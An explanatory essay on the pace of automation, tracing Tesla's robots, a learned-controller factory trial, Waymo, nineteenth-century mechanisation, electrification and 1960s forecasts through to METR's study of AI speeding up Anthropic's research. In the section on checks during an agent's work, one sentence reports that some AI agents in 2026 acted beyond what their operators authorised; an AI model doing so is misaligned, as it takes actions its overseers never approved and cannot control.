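Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told CBS News in April 2018 that the company had removed a complex network of conveyor belts because it didn't work. He wrote on Twitter that excessive automation had been his mistake and that "humans are underrated". One robot, which was meant to place fluffy fibreglass mats on battery packs, often failed to pick them up. Musk later said the mats turned out to be unnecessary.

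Tesla reached 5,000 cars in a week at the end of June 2018, with help from an extra assembly line in a large tent, where workers did more by hand.

A soft mat is difficult for a fixed-sequence machine because it takes a slightly different shape each time. One unreliable robot can also hold up the whole line, even if the parts on it are separate. If 50 stations have no storage space between them, the line runs only when they all do. When each station works 99% of the time and breakdowns are independent, the line runs about 61% of the time ($0.99^{50}$).

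### A trial of learned controllers on a motor line

Flexible cables pose a similar problem to Tesla's mats. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested learned controllers on an electric-motor line in Pohang, South Korea. Most of the line already ran automatically, but a person still had to insert three power cables into each motor and solder them. The cables bend, the motors arrive in random positions, and each cable has a clearance of only 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres.

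The researchers used learned controllers only for the parts of the job that vary. One controller learned to pick up a motor at the correct angle, and others learned from human demonstrations to guide the cable and the soldering iron. Each task needed less than 20 minutes of recorded data. A conventional program still set the order of the steps, and the robot made predictable movements by repeating motions engineers had taught it.

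The engineers also designed a way for the robot to recover from one common error, a stuck cable. A force sensor under the motor detected the problem, which the cameras often couldn't see. The robot then pulled the cable back a few millimetres and tried again.

The system ran for 5 hours and 10 minutes, not counting three stoppages, and processed 108 motors. It succeeded in 322 of 324 cable operations, or 99.4%. If the two failures were on different motors, 106 of the 108 motors, or 98.1%, were done correctly on the first attempt. With so few failures, the true failure rate per operation could plausibly be anywhere from below 0.1% to about 2.2%.

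Both failures happened because a cable snapped into its hole, vibrated and briefly looked fully inserted. The learned success detector classified the insertion as complete, so the conventional program moved on to the next step. An operator found both faults during routine inspection and repaired each in about 47 seconds. The errors did little harm because they affected separate motors and a person checked the product before it went any further.

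The system also needed an operator to load parts and remove finished motors every 12 to 15 minutes. Two of the three stoppages happened because the operator forgot to load cables, which the system couldn't detect, and the third happened because solder jammed in its feeder. The robot averaged 159 seconds per motor, compared with 141 for experienced workers, but it didn't need rest breaks.

Kim and colleagues also tried simpler learned controllers that worked from whole camera images, including a large pretrained model. With the same amount of data, these did worse than conventional methods at inserting cables. The successful controllers worked from images that the engineers had narrowed to the relevant motor or hole, so learning supplemented the structured environment but didn't replace it. Development took more than a year. All the researchers work for Neuromeka, which makes the system and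 owns the factory. A learned monitor slowed or stopped the robot when people came near, but the monitor has no safety certification.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis face far more unplanned events than a motor line, and an error can kill someone. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It estimates that they had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. They had 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, about 3 instead of about 58.

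The company did this analysis itself, although it used crash reports that it must file with the federal government. It adjusted the comparison for where its cars drive and for injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Injuries fell by 96% in collisions at junctions but by only 48% in front-to-rear collisions. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, so they still benefit from a structured environment.

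People also help the cars with confusing situations. Waymo (2026) says that in February it had about 70 remote-assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The fleet was providing more than 400,000 rides a week, so even if every agent were always busy, they would spend less than two minutes per ride on average.

Waymo's remote assistance agents give advice but don't steer the cars, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Only a special team in the United States, which responds to crashes and other safety incidents, can move a stopped vehicle. Senator Markey's office (2026) investigated remote assistance at seven companies and criticised the industry for inconsistent safety practices and a lack of transparency.

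Remote assistance avoids part of the problem Bainbridge described. An airline pilot may never encounter unreliable airspeed in a career, but a team that serves thousands of cars can see unusual situations every day. A car can also usually slow down or stop while it waits for advice, which gives the agent time to understand the scene. Remote assistance works less well when many cars need help for the same reason, just as having three airspeed probes helps less when one cause can affect them all. If a power cut disabled every traffic light in a city, hundreds of cars might need advice at once, and 70 agents could not answer them all quickly.

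Waymo's record is strong evidence that a system with learned components can handle a dangerous, open environment better than people do. It is weaker evidence about long tasks. A taxi ride involves many decisions, but the car keeps measuring its position and correcting its course, so a small steering error on one street seldom affects a decision ten streets later. An agent that misunderstands a customer's request may receive no correction until it delivers the finished work.

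### Checks during an agent's work

Developers can give agents some of this correction by adding checks. Li and colleagues use the formula for the longest chain to calculate how far apart the checks can be, with *s* now the chance that the work between two checks is free of errors. If steps are 99.9% reliable and *s* is 95%, checks can be 51 steps apart, so the chain of 1,000 steps needs 20 of them. If the checks correct 95% of the faulty stretches and never spoil correct work, the whole chain succeeds about 95% of the time, as it did when the machine repaired its own errors.

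The checks need information from outside the agent's record. Someone who reads only the agent's report can't tell whether a court judgment it cites exists, but they can find out by searching court records. Checks also have to come before irreversible actions. Returning an agent to an earlier saved state may repair its files, but it can't unsend an email or cancel a payment.

Simple engineering can prevent some of these errors. An agent that gets no reply to a payment request may send it again and pay twice. A programmer can attach a unique label to each request so that the receiving system ignores the second copy. Like the stop on a loom, the label works without judgement by the machine. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which such labels reduced duplicate actions from 28% to 4%.

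An action unrelated to the assigned task is harder to plan for. In 2026 some AI agents went beyond what their operators had authorised. A fixed-sequence machine cannot fail this way because its designers chose all its actions in advance. Strict limits on an agent's access reduce the danger, but they also leave the agent fewer ways to deal with an unplanned event.

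## How fast earlier automation spread, and how forecasts of it fared

Even a reliable machine has little effect on an economy until firms adopt it and reorganise their work around it. Steam power took most of the nineteenth century to spread through American manufacturing. Electric motors first drove factory machinery in the 1880s, but productivity didn't surge until the 1920s. In the 1960s some well-informed people expected computers to transform work much faster than steam or electricity had.

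### Hand and machine production in the 1890s

In 1894 the US Congress asked the Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, to compare production by hand and by machine before the people who remembered the older methods died. Wright's staff found pairs of establishments that made the same product, one by hand and one by machine, and recorded how long workers spent on each operation. The results were published in 1899 as Hand and Machine Labor and filled almost 1,600 pages. Wright wanted an overall figure for the time saved, but he thought it was impossible to calculate.

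More than a century later, the economic historians Atack, Margo and Rhode digitised the data. Their 2019 paper, *“Automation” of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*, gives the example of men's laced shoes. A shoemaker made one pair in 72 operations, while a factory made 1,500 pairs in 173, and Wright's staff scaled both to 100 pairs. Steam drove machines in 80 of the factory's operations. The shoemaker also carved a last, a wooden form in the shape of the customer's foot, which took 54 minutes per pair. The factory skipped this step by buying lasts in standard sizes and using them for thousands of pairs. Some of the time it saved came from not fitting shoes to each customer.

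Averaged across about 600 products, machine production took a seventh of the labour time of hand production. Few of the old tasks disappeared altogether:

| What happened to the hand task | Share of hand tasks | Share of hand labour time |
|---|---|---|
| Matched a single factory task | 67% | 60% |
| Split into several factory tasks | 13% | 19% |
| Merged with others into one factory task | 11% | 12% |
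| Regrouped in a more complex way | 4% | 5% |
| Dropped | 4% | 3% |

A third of the factories' tasks were new, and these took up 16% of factory labour time. Some workers ran the steam engines. Others supervised, inspected or packed, because no single worker was responsible for the finished product any more.

Steam or water power drove about 48% of the factories' tasks, and people did the rest by hand, often with the same simple tools as before. Factories used power most often where they had merged several hand tasks into one. A heavy sewing machine, for instance, could attach a shoe's outsole and lock its supporting shank in place at once. But powered machines were not always automatic. The machine that trimmed surplus leather cut very fast, and its operator had to guide each shoe skilfully to avoid ruining it.

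### How much of the saving came from power

Atack, Margo and Rhode (2022), in *Mechanization Takes Command?*, compared 4,405 matched operations or groups of operations. On average, the factories needed only 17% of the hand labour time for them, and they had mechanised 55%. A simplified version of the researchers' regression is

$$\ln\frac{T_{\text{machine}}}{T_{\text{hand}}} = b - 1.04\,M$$

Here *T* is the labour time for an operation, and *M* is 1 if the factory used power for it and 0 if it didn't. The term *b* differs between products and averages about −1.19. Factories therefore took about 30% of the hand time for an operation even without power ($e^{-1.19}$), and about 11% with it ($e^{-2.23}$).

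By this estimate, power accounts for about a third of the average gain, measured in logarithms. The true share may be smaller, because owners probably mechanised the operations where they expected to save the most time. To allow for this, a team member who knew the history of technology sorted the verbs for the hand operations without consulting the 1899 data. The sorting separated operations that engineers of the time could have mechanised, such as cutting and sewing, from those that depended more on judgement, such as making and overseeing. The researchers used it to separate the effect of power from the owners' choices, and concluded that power explains between a quarter and a third of the gain.

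Much of the rest came from dividing the work more finely and producing in larger quantities. The median worker did two tasks in hand production and one in a factory. Atack, Margo and Rhode found in a related paper, *Deskilling*, that powered machinery explained only 7–15% of the shift from craft workers to less skilled ones.

The products aren't a representative sample, and Wright's staff looked for the most modern factories. Their records of hand production were about three decades older on average than their records of machine production. The data therefore show how much labour a completed switch to machines could save, but not how quickly the switch happened.

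Atack and colleagues report that mechanised establishments produced almost none of America's manufacturing output in 1800 and about 94% of it in 1904. Labour productivity would have needed to grow by 1.8% a year throughout the nineteenth century to match the nearly sixfold gain in the sample. The researchers roughly estimate that it grew by 1.5%. The gain looks revolutionary when the old and new methods are compared directly, but people at the time experienced it as growth of one or two per cent a year.

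### Electric motors and rebuilt factories

Electric motors were first used to drive factory machinery in about 1883, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). According to David (1990), motors still provided less than 5% of the power for American factory machinery in 1899 and took roughly another two decades to reach half. By 1929 their share was about 78%.

Productivity growth sped up even later. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) measure productivity as output relative to the combined inputs of labour and capital. In manufacturing, it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

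In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long metal shafts under the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The whole system turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop an entire room. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work.

The first electric motors replaced the steam engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. Later, factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. The largest gains came when every machine had its own motor (unit drive). Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in lighter, single-storey buildings that no longer had to support heavy shafts. They could also change one section without shutting down the others.

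David and Wright explain the long delay mainly by the cost of replacing factories that still worked. Suppose a steam-powered factory cost $10,000 a year to run and an electric one would cost $7,000, plus $5,000 a year in interest and depreciation on the new building. An owner who had already paid for a steam factory would keep it, because $10,000 is less than $12,000. In general, replacement pays only if

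$$r_{\text{new}} + k < r_{\text{old}}$$

where *r* is the yearly running cost and *k* is the yearly cost of the new investment. But somebody who needed a new factory anyway would also have to pay for a steam-powered building. If that cost $4,000 a year, steam would cost $14,000 in total, and electricity would be the better choice.

Electric factories would therefore spread about as fast as old ones wore out or industry expanded. If factories last 40 years and owners replace them at an even rate, half the old ones are still in use after 20 years. Motors spread at roughly that pace after 1899, though many went into existing buildings.

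Manufacturing output rose by 64% between 1919 and 1929 while hours worked fell by 5%, according to Devine's figures. The electric motor was one of several causes. Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914. The end of mass immigration from Europe also made labour scarcer, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more selectively and keeping workers longer.

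David and Wright also used electrification to forecast the effects of computers. In 1999 they saw signs that computers, after a similar delay, would soon speed up productivity growth as electric motors had. American productivity growth did pick up around that time, as the precedent suggested, but it slowed again in the mid-2000s, whereas the surge of the 1920s began an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s.

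### Herbert Simon's twenty years

Forecasters in the 1960s mostly expected change to come faster than it did. Herbert Simon, whose argument about relative advantage was discussed earlier, was also a founder of AI research. In 1957 he and Allen Newell announced that machines "that think, that learn, and that create" already existed. They predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) notes that Simon and Newell, though very well informed, expected extreme changes within about a decade.

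Simon's best-known forecast is that machines would be capable of "any work a man can do" within twenty years. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* attributes it to his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, which would make the deadline 1985. *This week in The History of AI* attributes it to the 1960 book *The New Science of Management Decision*, which would make it 1980. The forecast was wrong in either case, because even in 1985 computers could do well at formal problems and in narrow fields where experts had written out the rules, but could not do most ordinary jobs.

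Simon was wrong about when machines would have this capability. He didn't claim that firms would adopt such machines at once, and he didn't expect mass unemployment. His principle of relative advantage implies that people can still have useful work even if machines are better at everything. He expected the average American family to earn $28,000 a year, in 1966 dollars, soon after 2000. *Automation Anxiety* (2013) quotes a review by the economist Robert Heilbroner, who doubted that people would find enough to spend such incomes on. Incomes grew much more slowly than Simon expected, so Heilbroner's doubt hasn't been tested.

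### The Triple Revolution

In March 1964 a group of American academics, activists and writers sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. One of the three revolutions was "cybernation", the combination of computers and self-regulating machines. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) argued that cybernation would allow almost unlimited production with less and less human labour, and that it was developing much faster than the agricultural and industrial revolutions had. The committee concluded that jobs would no longer be a workable way to distribute income, so the government should guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

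The committee supported this with recent figures. Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, well above the historical average, yet unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5%. By its count, private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs between 1957 and 1962 through its own efforts. A durable machine could cost as little as a third of the yearly wages of the worker it replaced, so it could pay for itself in four months.

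The forecast about jobs was the first to fail. The committee thought the private sector might not create a significant number of jobs in the coming years, but private employers added more than nine million between 1964 and 1969, and unemployment fell to 3.5%.

The committee was also wrong about the speed of adoption. If machines that paid for themselves in four months had been available for most jobs, firms would have had good reason to buy them quickly, and growth in output per hour should have accelerated. Instead, it slowed in the 1970s. The committee overestimated the machines' abilities too. It repeated Secretary of Labor Willard Wirtz's claim that new machines had, on average, skills equivalent to a high-school diploma, although no machine of 1964 could have read a textbook or followed a new supervisor's instructions.

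### The commission of 1966

Congress set up a commission on automation in August 1964. The New York Review of Books wrote that its purpose was to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment" and noted that only two of its fourteen members were economists. The members also included trade-union leaders and IBM's chairman, Thomas Watson, who dissociated himself from any recommendations about computers because his company sold them.

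In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress blamed high unemployment mainly on weak demand rather than on machines. Its chairman, Howard Bowen, noted in the introduction that unemployment had fallen from 5.4% to about 4% since the government began cutting taxes in 1964. Machines kept improving during those two years, so they can't have been the main reason people had lacked work.

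The two groups' arithmetic was almost the same. Bowen expected output per hour to keep growing by about 3% a year and the labour force by 1.9%. If working hours stayed the same, output would have to grow by about 5% a year (1.03 × 1.019 ≈ 1.05) to keep unemployment from rising. The Triple Revolution committee had calculated that the economy needed to grow by $30 billion a year, which was also about 5% at the time. The committee thought demand could not grow that fast, while the commission thought it could if government policy supported it. Demand grew faster than 5% in each of the next few years.

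This test is imperfect because the committee had argued that military spending was hiding the effects of cybernation, and the Vietnam War soon increased that spending. But most of the fall to 4% came before spending on the war peaked.

The commission was right about employment in the years that followed. Bowen thought productivity growth might speed up over the next decade, but it didn't. He also took the harm to particular groups seriously. Coal mining employment had fallen by 46% between 1947 and 1954, and whole communities had suffered. The commission therefore recommended a minimum income for families and public jobs for people who could not find other work. These remedies overlapped with the committee's, although the commission rejected the committee's diagnosis.

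The committee's main mistake was to treat high unemployment as proof that automation had caused it, and people could make the same mistake with AI. The recent fall in employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI is better evidence than a national unemployment rate, because it comes from comparing groups within the same economy. But employment in those occupations may also have fallen for other reasons.

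### Adoption of AI so far

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI to produce goods or services. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. The bureau has since broadened the question, so its later, higher figures aren't directly comparable.

The spread of AI can be compared with electrification using odds, the share that has adopted a technology divided by the share that hasn't. The odds for AI rose 2.8-fold in 23 months. If electric motors spread steadily from 5% of factory power in 1899 to 50% in 1919, their odds took about seven years to rise by the same factor.

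This comparison makes AI adoption look faster than it is, because a firm can count as an AI user if a few employees use a chatbot for part of their work, while the figures for motors measure the share of factory power that motors supplied. A factory with one small motor would have counted as an adopter by the Census Bureau's standard long before it depended on electricity.

A similar gap exists between trying AI agents and relying on them. In a McKinsey survey published in November 2025, 23% of respondents said their organisations were scaling up an agent somewhere in the business. No more than 10% said they were doing so in any single function, such as marketing or finance.

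### Automation with and without learned systems

Surveys of AI use leave out automation that doesn't involve AI. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) used a language model to classify 18,797 work tasks under the conditions of each of 124 economies. They call a task exposed if current technology could feasibly take over a substantial part of the labour it requires. The exposed share ranges from 3.3% of tasks in South Sudan to 61.6% in China.

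The researchers also used the model to classify whether a learned system would be central to automating each exposed task. The answer was yes for about 35% of exposed tasks in the poorest countries and more than 70% in the richest. Fixed rules, as in a program that processes standard forms, could automate more than half of the exposed tasks in low-income countries and about a quarter in rich ones. Older methods could therefore still take over many tasks, so a future rise in automation would not by itself show that learned systems had caused it.

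These figures describe what firms could do rather than what they have done, and a language model may be wrong about what language models are good for. However, the classifications improved predictions of how many firms use AI in 19 of the 23 European countries that the researchers held back for testing. Across 95 countries, they were also associated with what people use Anthropic's Claude for, weakly for individual tasks and more strongly for broad types of work.

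The Atlas also suggests why a technology that is available everywhere can be useful in only some places. In low-income countries, 43% of the classifications would change from unexposed to exposed if American conditions applied, compared with only 7% in high-income countries. The model's explanations often mentioned machinery, digital records and connected computer systems, which firms need before they can automate the work. For example, an agent may be available to anyone with an internet connection, but it can't process a firm's invoices if they exist only on paper.

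### Fast software and slow reorganisation

Unlike a motor, a new AI model can reach millions of users on the same day, and users don't have to rebuild their premises to use it. In the replacement formula, *k* is therefore small for a firm that only adds an AI tool to its existing work, but it can be much larger for a firm that reorganises.

Suppose an office process costs £100,000 a year, and an AI tool that needs no other changes would reduce this to £95,000. Redesigning the process around agents would reduce it to £60,000, but new computer systems, training and mistakes during the changeover would cost £300,000. Spread over five years, that would add £60,000 a year, bringing the annual total to £120,000. The firm will buy the tool and leave the process as it is, much as the Taftville mill used a new motor to turn its old shafts. It would immediately count as an adopter in a survey, although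 it has obtained only an eighth of the possible saving in running costs.

In the results from the 1890s, powered machinery accounted for at most about a third of the gain from moving to factory production. If AI is similar, tests of how much time it saves on existing tasks will underestimate its eventual effect on productivity, possibly by a lot, but overestimate how soon firms will benefit.

AI might also make reorganisation cheaper, which a motor could not do. Atack and colleagues suggested in 2019 that AI could reduce the cost of reassigning and rearranging tasks. If agents halved the cost of the office's redesign to £150,000, the yearly total would fall to £90,000, and the firm would save money by going ahead. So far there is much better evidence that people start using AI quickly than that firms reorganise around it quickly. The delay may well be shorter than it was for electricity,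 because offices can replace software sooner than factories could replace buildings, but we can't infer how much shorter from the history of motors.

New firms may be the best place to look for early effects of AI because they have no old process to replace. Somebody building a factory in the 1920s could likewise choose a single-storey layout from the start. If AI follows the same pattern, the largest gains will appear in new firms first, and the effect on the whole economy will depend on how quickly those firms take business from older ones.

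## Whether automation speeds up its own development

An electric motor could drive a loom but not design a better motor. AI systems already write much of the code that AI companies use to build newer ones. If each system shortens the time needed to build the next, progress could keep accelerating, and the history of steam and electricity would be a poor guide to its speed. But some earlier machines also helped people make better machines without any of them setting off runaway growth.

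### Machine tools, compilers and chip design

Machine tools cut many of the metal parts in a new machine tool. In a screw-cutting lathe, a long guide screw moves the cutting tool along the workpiece. The London engineer Henry Maudslay built an influential lathe of this kind around 1800. Such a lathe could cut screws, including guide screws for more lathes, faster and more evenly than a person with hand tools. But it copied the errors in its own guide screw onto every screw it cut. Somebody had to find and correct those errors before the next lathe could be more accurate.

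Flat surfaces posed a similar problem. Joseph Whitworth, who had worked for Maudslay, promoted a method in which fitters compared three metal plates in pairs and scraped off the high spots by hand. Two plates can fit each other if one is slightly domed and the other slightly hollow, but three plates can all fit one another only if all are flat. Manufacturers used these plates as a reference when they built more accurate machines. Each generation of tools saved labour on shaping metal, but the most accurate work still needed skilled people.

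A compiler can translate its own source code, as Tim Hart and Mike Levin showed at MIT in 1962 with a compiler for the language Lisp. Suppose programmers improve a compiler so that the programs it produces run 20% faster. If they translate this new version with the old compiler, it produces faster programs but still runs at the old speed itself. If the new compiler then translates its own source code, the result runs 20% faster too. Repeating this step gives no further speedup, because the same rules applied to the same code produce the same program.

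The developers of GCC, a widely used compiler, build it in three stages, using the compiler from each stage to build the next, and check that the last two match. Compiling it again then brings no further improvement until a programmer has another idea. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting estimated that such ideas doubled the speed of programs only about every 18 years.

Chip design comes closer to a lasting loop. Intel's engineers hand-drew the roughly 2,300 transistors of its first microprocessor, released in 1971. Software running on earlier chips now arranges billions of transistors. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but the time between doublings didn't shrink. People still had to decide what each chip should do, check the design and build the factories. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that a doubling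 took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, calls this pattern weak recursion, in which a technology is a key input to making better versions of itself. He considers it normal in the history of technology. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, a technology would plan and build its successor autonomously, which Ball says has never happened as far as anyone knows.

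### The bottleneck formula

The work that people still do limits how much a partly automated process can speed up. If *a* is the share of the original working time that machines take over, and they do that part *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-a) + a/s}$$

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the part of a task that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can go. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI does 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. That part now takes 8 days, but people still need 20 days for the rest, so the project takes 28 days, about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it could be at most 5 times faster.

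| Share of the work automated | Overall speed-up if that part is 10 times faster | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 100% | 10 | No limit |

AI companies have already seen large gains in one step produce only small gains overall. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, had sped up one routine in the training of the company's Gemini models by 23%. This cut total training time by 1%, which implies that the routine had accounted for only about 5% of the total.

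The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic's developers each produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had coding agents. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If writing code took up half of a developer's time, doing it eight times as fast would speed up the whole job only 1.8 times.

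The formula also shows that progress can accelerate considerably while people still do part of the work. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the report for overlooking this possibility.

### METR's study of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They published their findings on 5 November. According to METR's report, which the blog thezvi quotes, Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

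METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's own earlier estimate was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

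METR also judged, more broadly, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, though it considers this very uncertain. On the simplest reading, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. Rodriguez's *AI is now building AI twice as fast* summarises the reasoning that METR could publish. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) as the cause. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think they could explain why it lasted. The acceleration began at about the time Claude became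 able to write code by itself for hours.

People are still central to this work. Staff told METR that AI mainly assists them rather than making fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted much of METR's original report of about 100 pages. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The redactions weaken the 80% estimate more than the 1.9, because the case for the 80% depends largely on evidence the public can't see.

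#### Twelve times as productive

The Indian Express reports that employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

The bottleneck formula shows that a large speed-up on part of the work can produce a much smaller overall speed-up. If AI caused all of the 1.9-fold acceleration by making part of the work 12 times faster, that part was about 52% of the work. Even if AI did that part instantly, the overall speed-up would rise only to about 2.1-fold. Any large further acceleration would have to come from AI taking over more of the remaining steps.

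Research doesn't fit the formula exactly, because people can sometimes replace a slow step with a lot of automated work. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people now find promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which ones work. A laboratory that can test all ten has less need for someone who can pick the best one in advance. The formula would then underestimate the speedup, although it would overestimate it if the extra results gave people more to check.

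### Other explanations for the faster pace

The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the same test scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off improvement. After allowing for that, he finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 14. A single jump of 5 would bring one year's gain to 19, but the next year's gain would return to 14 unless the company made another such jump.

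Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the test scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic didn't redact, not the main reason for its conclusion. METR says that the redacted evidence made it take the higher figure more seriously. This is a reasonable defence of METR's judgement, but outsiders can't use redacted evidence to choose between 1.4 and 1.9.

Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. Naam thinks this explains much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models, and METR acknowledges that the company's earlier pace may have been unusually slow. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced by it.

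A similar acceleration has happened before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of models that reason in writing and with companies' growing use of reinforcement learning. New training methods can therefore nearly double the pace of progress for a time, whether or not AI does much of the research.

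According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration, but they leave open how much of the gain came from AI. METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute this, because companies also spend money on things other than training. Ball points out that running AI models takes computing power too, and that every leading company has greatly increased its use of these models for programming, designing experiments and generating training data.

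Spending and AI overlap as explanations for faster research. If Anthropic pays for ten times as many agents and gets more research done, an economist can attribute the result to spending, and METR can attribute it to AI. Both would be right about the past year, but their explanations would suggest different forecasts. Progress that depends on rapidly rising spending will slow when the company can no longer increase its budget as quickly, unless the agents have improved enough to make up the difference.

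### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Separating these possibilities requires a model of how AI progress feeds back into research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) developed one in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September, before METR's study appeared. Lead author Tom Cunningham works at METR. The researchers ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

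In the simplest model, whether automation speeds up its own development depends on an elasticity, the percentage by which a technology's yearly improvement changes when the level it has already reached rises by 1%. If the elasticity is 0.5, a technology that has become four times as good gains twice as much each year from the same research effort. That is half as much in proportion to its level, so growth slows. If the elasticity is 1.5, the technology gains eight times as much, and its proportional growth doubles. Estimates for industries from agriculture to semiconductors are well below 1, which explains why chip makers needed ever more researchers to keep up a steady pace.

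AI adds a second loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable models and those models help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for this loop to sustain itself. With simplified symbols, it is

$$r \cdot e \cdot c > 1$$

The first term, *r*, is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%. The second, *e*, is the proportional increase in research effort when AI gains one point on Epoch's index. The third, *c*, is the number of points AI gains as algorithms improve. The researchers estimate *r* at about 1 and *c* at about 6.5, so *e* has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

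Cunningham and colleagues estimate that engineers' actual gain from AI is about 9% for each point that a model's score rises. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, the benefit of AI to engineers was uncertain and possibly zero. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is about 9% a point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4. The researchers think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, so the true figure may be lower.

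Feedback below the threshold can still have a large effect. In the logarithms that the model uses, a 9% gain is about 0.087, and the strength of the loop is 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. If people improve the algorithms by 1%, the better models eventually add another 0.56%, which leads to a further 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. A loop of this strength could more than double the rate of progress as long as outside inputs kept growing, but progress would fade if that growth stopped. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has nearly doubled is therefore compatible with feedback that can't sustain itself.

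The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of each extra point to be rising. The polls at Anthropic also suggest a rise. Employees' estimates of their own productivity doubled within a few months, between Claude Mythos 5 and the best internal model. If those models are fewer than five points apart on the index, estimated productivity rose by more than 15% per point. But the polls are very weak evidence, and research effort rises by less than an engineer's productivity because labour is only one input to research.

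The other estimates are uncertain too. The value of *r* depends on the assumption that research effort triples each year. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster. If algorithmic progress hasn't sped up to match, *r* is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

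#### Growth spurts

AI may also speed up only some parts of AI development. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes whose computing costs add up:

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

Here *A* is overall efficiency, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the efficiencies of the two processes. If each process uses half the resources and AI improves only the second, overall efficiency can at most double. Progress would accelerate at first and then stall, as in the research project that still needed 20 days of human work.

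Such spurts are most likely in work where a program can easily check the result, such as making a model run faster. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI progress might accelerate more in programming and mathematics than in messier work. The feedback could then sustain itself inside AI companies while doing much less for the rest of the economy.

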